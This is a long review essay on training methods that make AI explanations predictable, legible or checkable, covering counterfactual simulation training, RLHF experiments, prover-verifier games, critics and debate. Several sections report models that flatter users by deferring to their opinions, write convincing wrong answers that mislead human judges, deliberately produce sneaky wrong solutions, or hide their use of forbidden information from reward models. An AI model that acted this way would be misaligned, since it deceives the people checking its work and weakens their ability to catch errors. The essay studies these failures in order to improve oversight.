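In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models by rewarding a chain of thought when it let a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pair each question with a changed version. In one form of the method, the original contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the changed version leaves the cue out. In the other form, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking what appears last after a forest fire instead of first. The researchers keep only related questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about the correct answer, so the simulator can't succeed just by answering the question itself.
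2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the changed version. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction matches and 0 if it doesn't. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped, misled or made no difference.
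4. If the reasoning scores 0, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Where a cue changed the answer, the rewritten text says so outright.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the failed reasoning less probable.

The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad) + ε)

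Here p(good) is the probability the model gives to a successful piece of reasoning and the answer that follows it, and p(bad) is the same probability for a failed one. The tiny number ε keeps the logarithm finite. R is a weight, which Hase and Potts set to 5 when the reasoning changed whether the simulator's prediction was right.

Neither the score nor the formula uses the correct answer. Hase and Potts say they take no position on which evidence a model ought to use, so a trained model may keep deferring to professors as long as it states this in its reasoning.

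### What the training improved

Most of the experiments used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. On general-knowledge questions with two options, the training cues changed its answer 35 per cent of the time. To measure how well a simulator could tell when this had happened, Hase and Potts combined its recall (the share of influenced answers that it identified) with its rate of false alarms:

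cue score = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of cue influence, SNLI | gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 87% |
| Cue score, cues that favour an option | Qwen3-235B | 34% | 72% |
| Cue score, cues that count against an option | Qwen3-235B | 53% | 57% |
| Accuracy added by the reasoning, SNLI, related questions | gpt-oss-120b | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
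| Accuracy added by the reasoning, questions about justice, related questions | gpt-oss-120b | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Correct answers, science and engineering | gpt-oss-120b | 90.2% | 90.1% |

False alarms stayed below 3 per cent on SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper reports that the cue score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The SNLI recall figures alone imply a rise of at least 57 points, so those figures may come from a separate run. The model also improved on kinds of cue it hadn't been trained on. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B in its instructions helped too, but by only about 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

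When a cue counted against an option, such as a hidden comment marking it as incorrect, the model learned to report the cue's influence on the training questions but not on new ones.

Related questions were harder still, and simulators became only about 2 percentage points more accurate on them. On two of the four datasets, simulators improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because of the reasoning. They predicted those answers better even without reading it. Simulators didn't improve at all on general-knowledge questions.

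Another experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue it hadn't seen would affect its answer. It discussed one kind of cue at random, which was useless when the changed question contained another kind. When the cue is in the original question, it is an obvious thing for the model to mention, but a related question can differ in almost any way. Overseers usually face this harder problem, because they want to use an explanation the model has already given to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar case.

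Training usually changed accuracy by no more than 1 or 2 points, and the changes tended to be drops. A trained model therefore makes about as many mistakes as before, so if readers catch more of them, it must be because of what the model's reasoning shows.

### When reporting an influence exposes a mistake

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The user adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but called the matter minor and answered no, without saying that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

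This serves both aims of oversight. A reader can predict that the model would have answered yes if the user had kept quiet, and can see that the actual answer rests on flattery. The final answer is no better than before, but the reasoning gives readers grounds to reject it.

Such an admission would nearly always have accompanied a wrong answer in these experiments, because 80 per cent of the cues pointed to a wrong option. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time without a cue, and is equally likely to follow right and wrong cues that contradict its answer. A wrong cue would contradict a right answer on 72 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.9), and a right cue would contradict a wrong answer on 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). About 97 per cent of the answers changed by a cue would therefore be wrong.

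If the cues came from an expert who was right 95 per cent of the time, the two figures would be 4.5 and 9.5 per cent, and about two-thirds of the changed answers would be corrections. The model's reasoning would be just as accurate about the cues' influence and as useful for predicting the model, but a reader who took every admission of influence as a sign of error would usually be wrong. The reader would also need to know how reliable the expert is to interpret an admission correctly.

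The paper may contain another case of this. Qwen3-235B had to say why a man who set fire to a restaurant's waste bin was guilty of arson, and was given the opinion of Robert Sapolsky, a Stanford neuroscientist, as a cue. After training, the model argued for one option, then deferred to Sapolsky and chose the other. Sapolsky's option looks right, because malice in arson normally includes recklessness, although Hase and Potts describe the model's own argument as correct. A reader could reasonably have dismissed a neuroscientist's view of criminal law and so rejected an answer that was probably right.

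The training can also affect how often the model follows cues. A simulator that can't see the reasoning rarely predicts that a cue changed the answer, so reasoning usually gets the extra weight only when a cue did change it. Giving those examples more weight teaches the model to follow cues as well as to report their influence. With a weight of 5, large models followed cues about as often as before. Hase and Potts warn that a higher weight can make them follow cues more often, while a lower one can both improve the reports and reduce the influence. A developer who trains for predictability without checking how often the model follows cues could end up with a model that reports their influence clearly but takes bad advice more often.

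### When the reader can't tell that the rule is wrong

*Self-CTRL* (2026), which also treats simulatability as a training goal, gives the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model reports this rule accurately, an overseer can predict that it will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer a request for a nerve-gas recipe. The overseer can also see that the rule is bad, because most people know that bath bombs are harmless and nerve gas isn't.

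Suppose the loan model refuses everyone who has changed jobs in the past year, and its explanation states this rule. An officer can then predict every such refusal, so the explanation gets the highest score for predictability. But it contains no evidence about whether people who have just changed jobs default more often. An officer who has studied repayment records might see that the rule is mistaken. Another might find it reasonable and accept refusals they would otherwise have questioned, yet the explanation would get the same training score with either officer.

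A reward for predictability does discourage some mistaken explanations. In their 2023 paper with the Casablanca example, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it defend the answer it had rejected. Predictions based on those explanations matched the model's answers to related questions only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for its normal explanations. When a model argues for something that its other answers contradict, the simulator predicts those answers incorrectly and the explanation scores badly. The doughnut answer was this kind of mistake, since the model would have said the opposite if the user hadn't given an opinion.

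A model that applies the same mistaken rule every time contradicts nothing and is easier to predict as a result. Such mistakes matter a great deal to an overseer because they recur, yet the reward gives the model no reason to reveal that they are mistakes. (Training on human approval, a different kind of reward, has problems of its own.)

### Explanations that misled the stronger simulators

Explanations that look more informative don't always help with prediction, either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of planting cues. Their system samples 30 responses to a prompt, picks out something unexpected and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in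 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently treated the inputs as the limits of the range because they were named "max" and "min".

The researchers used reports of such investigations to train two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own behaviour. Each report listed the causes the experiments supported, the causes they ruled out and the effect of each edit. The researchers then gave the models' explanations of new cases to five simulators of different strengths, which had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

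Explanations from the untrained models didn't help the simulators. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, and the trained models now made confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, many of which were false.

In a test with planted user opinions, after training, the smaller model attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had determined it, but also in 82 per cent of the cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to give this explanation without learning when it was true. The larger model did better, with 61 and 31 per cent.

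This result shows that training can make explanations more detailed without making them more accurate. A developer who tested only with a weak simulator would have concluded that the training worked. These models learned by imitating reports, without rewards or penalties from a simulator, so the result doesn't show that Hase and Potts's method misleads strong readers.

The same models did better when Karvonen and colleagues trained them to answer a narrower question, whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The smaller model answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where removing the user's opinion changed its behaviour and in 9 per cent of those where it didn't. On new investigations, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than the smaller Qwen but had seen only the conversation. Someone using this method has to think of the edit first, whereas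 an open-ended explanation might reveal a cause nobody had suspected.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. When they trained one model on data about another, it predicted the other model as well as that model predicted itself. Both results could be right, because the papers use different methods and one studies tidy tables of features while the other studies long, messy conversations. Tools that read a model's internal activations didn't help Opus 4.8 judge claims about Gemma. It ranked a true claim above a false one 81.4 per cent of the time from the conversation alone, and between 80.8 and 81.2 per cent of the time with each of three such tools.

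The randomNum case also shows that explaining a mistake is very different from detecting one. The follow-up question was why the model had given a range of 2 to 9 "when it should be 2 and 11", so whoever asked it had already found the error.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

All of these scores depend on the simulator using the explanation as a person would. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that simulators may barely use it. They used four language models as simulators to test explanations of models that sort text into categories, such as the profession described in a biography or the emotion in a comment. Half of the test cases were ones the sorting model had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have matched the model 50 per cent of the time.

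On several datasets, simulators matched the sorting model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time when they knew only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples of its answers. Even a simulator that matched every correct answer would have to match 40 per cent of the errors to reach 70 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Simulators evidently predicted many errors by making the same mistakes as the sorting models.

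Adding explanations changed few predictions, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. One method described the dentist category with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against it. Simulators' accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent with either method. Explicitly asking simulators to imitate the model generally made them less accurate. Explanations helped most clearly with categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators could rely less on their own judgement.

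An earlier study tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues showed that the labels create another shortcut. They wrote a trivial explanation that revealed which category each label stood for but contained no information about how the model decides. It scored higher than every real method they compared it with.

Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger ones might make more use of explanations. Mayne and colleagues and Hase and Potts also address part of the problem by comparing each prediction with one made without the explanation, which removes credit for what the simulator already knew. But an explanation can still score well by teaching the simulator about the task instead of the model.

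Explanations often seem to make a model easier to predict by helping the predictor reason about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading a model's chain of thought about one question raised the share of exact predictions on another question about the same passage by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written after the answer. When GPT-5-mini used Llama-3-8B's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain averaged 18 points, compared with 24 for predicting Llama itself. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from reasoning about the task that would help predict any model.

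An explanation can raise a predictability score by giving information about the correct answers (f in the loan example) or about the model (g). Information about the correct answers is more useful to someone checking an answer, but a developer who sees only the score can't tell which kind training has added.

### What happened when people made the predictions

The human test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* produced much smaller gains than most automated tests. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of about 0.05. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

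Two language models that did the same task in a larger set of tests improved by about 31 and 15 percentage points. Unlike the volunteers, the models could apparently decline to guess, so part of that improvement may come from guessing more often. But on the items that people had judged, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, which isn't much better than chance for yes-or-no questions.

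The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

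The study was small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models might explain themselves better, and some of Mayne and colleagues' results suggest they do. Even so, training that relies on an automated simulator could greatly improve scores while people hardly notice a difference.

### Has anyone tested whether people catch more errors?

None of the experiments described here asked people to decide whether a model's answer was wrong. The volunteers were explicitly told to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give the one they thought was correct. The annotators in Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper had to use a model's explanation to predict its answer to a related question. In the other experiments, language models made the predictions.

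The closest any of them came was an analysis of questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Without explanations, language-model judges often assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer to the follow-up question. With explanations, they did so less often, by as much as 30 percentage points for some kinds of follow-up. The paper takes this as a sign that explanations help to correct wrong answers. But the judges were predicting GPT-4's answer to a different question, so they could predict a different answer without suspecting that the first was wrong. The analysis also counts only how often they predicted the same answer, not whether they were correct when they predicted a different one.

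We don't yet know whether training for predictability makes people better or worse at catching errors. We have good reason to expect some benefit when a bad cue has decided an answer, because readers can see the cue's influence in the trained reasoning, and often the answer the model would otherwise have chosen. When the model follows a mistaken rule that sounds sensible, the training could help or hurt, depending on what the reader knows. The volunteers' increased confidence is a reason for caution, although they were rating their confidence in a prediction rather than in GPT-4's answer.

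A direct test would show people the same model's answers with reasoning from before and after the training. People would accept or reject each answer, and the researchers would tally these decisions separately for right and wrong answers. The same people could then predict the model's answers to changed questions. Hase and Potts have published their code, and their questions come with correct answers, so the test could use existing materials. The test would need to include mistakes that weren't caused by a planted cue, and participants with different levels of knowledge about the subject.

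## What happens when explanations are trained to win approval or to pass a check?

Unlike training for predictability, two other kinds of training reward a model based on how a reader judges its answer, so they are more directly relevant to whether people catch mistakes. In the first, the reader is a person or a model that imitates people's approval. In the second, a weaker model checks each solution, and the reward also depends on whether the solution is correct.

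### How approval can reward a convincing mistake

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and further training makes highly scored answers more likely. If p is again the model's accuracy, and r and w are the shares of its right and wrong answers that readers approve, then

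approval = p × r + (1 − p) × w.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and readers approve 70 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 55 per cent. To raise approval to 65 per cent by being right more often, the model would have to answer 83 per cent of the questions correctly. It could also reach 65 per cent without any more right answers if readers approved 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval only by the difference between the two approval rates, which is 30 percentage points at the start of this example. The worse readers are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the smaller that difference is and the less the training rewards being right.

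*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. A pilot study had found that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

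Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each argument and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
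|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance.

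The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the more readable program from before training had passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

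The researchers also trained models on actual correctness, using the right answers and the full sets of tests. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the other rewards. This suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the harm.

### Was the experiment fair?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to about 480 tokens each. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage.

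A judge who hasn't read the story can tell right answers from wrong ones only by how the argument sounds, so r and w in the formula above are nearly equal. Persuasion is then almost the only way to gain approval.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

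They didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the 28 per cent of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also didn't rerun the programming task. In that task, the experiment's code had cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they deliberately trained the model with a judge that lacked the passage, because real evaluators can't read everything either. Their paper doesn't mention that the passage was missing, and its absence makes the experiment weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The experiment still shows that a model trained to please such a judge can write arguments that also mislead people who have the passage but little time.

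Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in released products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. But flattering users differs from defending wrong answers well, and according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that RLHF makes models more agreeable is mostly observational.

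### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier, to make the prover's solutions easy to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They use "legibility" to mean how well a reader can tell whether a solution is correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover worked on school maths problems with known answers.

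1. The prover writes solutions, some of them wrong. The verifier learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
2. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful solution should be right and a sneaky one wrong, and both should convince the verifier.
3. Training rewards the prover according to its role, the verifier's score and the correct answer.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and train it again from its starting point. A trick that fooled the last verifier is now an example of a wrong solution, so the prover, which also starts afresh, has to find another one.
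5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, ideally until the sneaky prover can no longer find a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.

For the reward, let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

reward = s, if s > 0 and the solution fits the role

reward = −s, if s > 0 and it doesn't

reward = −1, if s ≤ 0

The helpful prover therefore gets less reward for a wrong solution the more convincing it is. Under RLHF, a wrong solution would get as much reward as an equally convincing right one.

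In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third round, it multiplied correctly but used 5 instead of 3 to work out Shawna's age, making her 15 and her father 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would catch the first mistake and miss the second.

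### What the game did for human checkers

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes what happened when researchers trained a model only to get the right answer. The model solved each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, took longer to judge these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

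Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the model before this training. So the game made the prover considerably more accurate and kept its solutions from ending up harder to check, but it didn't make them easier to check than they had been at the start.

This training raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60 per cent with this training and 80 per cent with training for correctness alone.

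Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover with the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was right. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the verifier still learned from each round's mistakes. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions didn't change significantly. Both this result and the finding that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds come from a pilot study with design flaws.

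| Reward | Model's accuracy | When people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human approval (Wen and colleagues) | Hardly changed | They approved more wrong answers |
| Correctness alone (Wen and colleagues) | Rose | They were often unsure about arguments, but judged programs with more confidence and better calibration |
| Correctness alone (Kirchner and colleagues) | Rose most | They were slower and less accurate |
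| Verifier's score alone (Kirchner and colleagues) | Could fall below 20% | No significant change |
| Verifier's score and correctness (Kirchner and colleagues) | Rose about half as far | They did about as well as before training |

Training for correctness alone helped people judge programs but not maths, perhaps because people can run a program to check it but have to follow a written solution. When people can check only by reading, the reward apparently has to depend on both correctness and the verifier's score.

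The game needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one kind of problem. It became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but hard to check. The verifier withstands only the attacks found during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this kind of training with "self-proving" models, which must prove each answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. Such a verifier can come with a guarantee that holds against every possible prover, but someone has to be able to write it.

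Among newer models, the more accurate ones still tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models and 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped was −0.39. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked second to last in helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking was also among the most accurate and ranked first. These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the correlation doesn't show that rewarding correctness made their reasoning less useful.

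### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the loss in accuracy because their prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same chain of thought. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn its working into a clear proof.

Kim and Lee built such a system from small models. They trained a solver only to be correct, then froze it. A "faithful" translator rewrites the solver's working so that the verifier will accept it, but keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

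| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax on accuracy almost disappeared because the translator kept the solver's answers 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary game may have done so badly here partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, so we don't know whether the solutions became easier for a person to check.

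Their reward has a drawback as a way to catch errors, because it gives the translator little incentive to make a wrong answer look doubtful. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier finds less convincing than average loses 2 points, while a more convincing one always loses less than 2. This leaves the verifier to catch the error.

A mathematical proof is both the explanation and the answer, so there is less to separate. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs that a verifier would score highly, and kept improving the verifier as the proofs got harder to check. At first, the verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it made up the flaws it listed, so they trained another model to check its criticisms. Using a lot of compute at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam,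 an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

Training a model against a checker evidently doesn't have to limit its performance. But Shao and colleagues had experts grade the proofs, and didn't test whether the training had made the proofs easier for people to check.

### What the text still tells a reader about the model

A reward for approval can remove the information a reader needs to predict the model. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a model maths problems along with a "math book" that included the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. The model answered correctly 18.1 percentage points more often than when the book held an unrelated solution, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

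The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of 16 responses to each problem. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that admitted breaking the rule. It was given only the text, so it couldn't detect a violation that the text didn't mention.

This selection gave users more right answers, which would have helped someone who only wanted to know whether to accept an answer. But the explanations would have given someone trying to predict the model no reason to expect it to do worse without the book. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also including in the reward model's input whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. They measured the kind of omission that makes predictions go wrong, but didn't ask anyone to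 make predictions.

Training against a checker could make text less informative about the model for a different reason. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as letting a reader verify a solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Suppose a solver multiplies all the numbers in a problem. It correctly calculates the age of Shawna's father as 5 × 3 × 3 = 45, and a translator can write a sound proof of 45 that leaves out the solver's rule. If Shawna were instead three years older than Aliya, her father would be 30, but the solver would still answer 45. A reader who had seen only the first proof would expect the solver to answer 30. The reader could still catch the mistake, because no sound proof of 45 would exist for the changed problem.

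Measures of readable reasoning can miss this problem. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The proof of 45 would score well on both, even though the solver reached its answer another way.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found a similar gap in very small models. They trained models to write an explanation of some code followed by a claim that a program could check. The claims were correct, and the checker's verdict could be read from the model's internal representation of the explanation 98.6 per cent of the time, but the explanations described unrelated algorithms. Larger models may not fail so badly, but a correct, checkable claim doesn't guarantee that the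 explanation before it is accurate.

Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee asked anyone to predict a model's answers to new questions, and no published experiment appears to have done this after training against a checker. The claim that such training makes text less useful for prediction therefore rests on argument rather than experiment. Researchers could test it by giving people or simulators either the solver's own working or the translation, then comparing how well each group predicts the solver's answers to changed problems.

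The loss might be small. People can predict little from working that has become unintelligible, and Hong and Roth found that most of the predictive benefit of reasoning text came from what it revealed about the task. A good proof would keep that information. A translation would be most misleading when the solver follows an odd rule that happens to give the right answer. Keeping the solver's original working alongside the proof would give an overseer some chance of finding that rule. Another reason to leave the original working out of the training, according to Kirchner and colleagues, is that pressure on a model's chain of thought could teach it to hide its intentions.

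## Do critiques and debates expose errors that a single explanation hides?

A model trained to win approval gains nothing by pointing out a flaw in its own answer. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan and cites the applicant's long employment record, but leaves out that it estimated a year's income from one good month. A loan officer who reads only this argument may never think to ask about the income. A second model, rewarded when the officer rejects the recommendation, has an incentive to point out the flawed estimate.

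Researchers have tested both critiques and debates. In a critique, a model reads an answer and points out its faults. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Both methods can reveal errors that people would otherwise miss, but a model rewarded for objecting may also object to correct answers.

### Critics that find bugs and invent them

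Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries. One summary in their data places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story is set in a video game. To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers working alone found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for reviewers who also saw up to eight of the model's critiques.

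The people who wrote the summaries then judged whether each of the reviewers' criticisms was valid. The valid share barely changed (73 per cent without the model's help, 71 per cent with it), but reviewers who had help made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary in this test had a flaw, so we can't tell how often the critiques would lead someone to reject a sound summary.

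McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, describe the bugs, and rank several critiques of the altered code, then used the rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. The contractors knew where at least one bug was, so they were less likely to be fooled by a critique that missed it.

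In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code just checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. It also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms, so these teams were better at telling real bugs from spurious ones. Jain and colleagues describe the teams as unable to exceed the AI's own performance, but that is true only of the number of bugs caught.

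The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

selection score = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers don't know which balance would be best for training other models.

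In the loan example, suppose a critic objects to 16 of the model's 20 errors and to 8 of its 80 sound decisions. Two-thirds of its objections are right. A critic that objected to all 100 decisions would miss no errors, but only a fifth of its objections would be right. The officer would learn nothing from the fact that it objected and would have to judge each objection on its content.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much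 reading a critique helps. The results suggest that a critic can direct people to errors that a reviewer has missed, even if most of the problems it reports are not serious.

### How a debate is supposed to work

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models to debate each other in a zero-sum game. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI gave the example of a model that recommends Alaska for a holiday, where the user has no easy way to tell whether Alaska is the best choice. If two models disagree and their full reasoning is too long to read, they can narrow the dispute to a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

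In Fok and Weld's maze example, people would have to trust that no shorter route existed. An opponent who can win by finding one has a reason to look, so if a capable opponent can't produce one, there probably isn't one.

Irving and colleagues make a related point using complexity theory. Certificates make "yes" answers to NP problems easy to check. With perfect play on both sides, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably larger. A typical PSPACE question is whether the first player in a board game can force a win within a certain number of moves. A lone adviser would have to list a reply to every possible sequence of opposing moves, and the list could be far too long to read. In a debate, each side plays as one of the players, and the judge only has to see who wins a single game.

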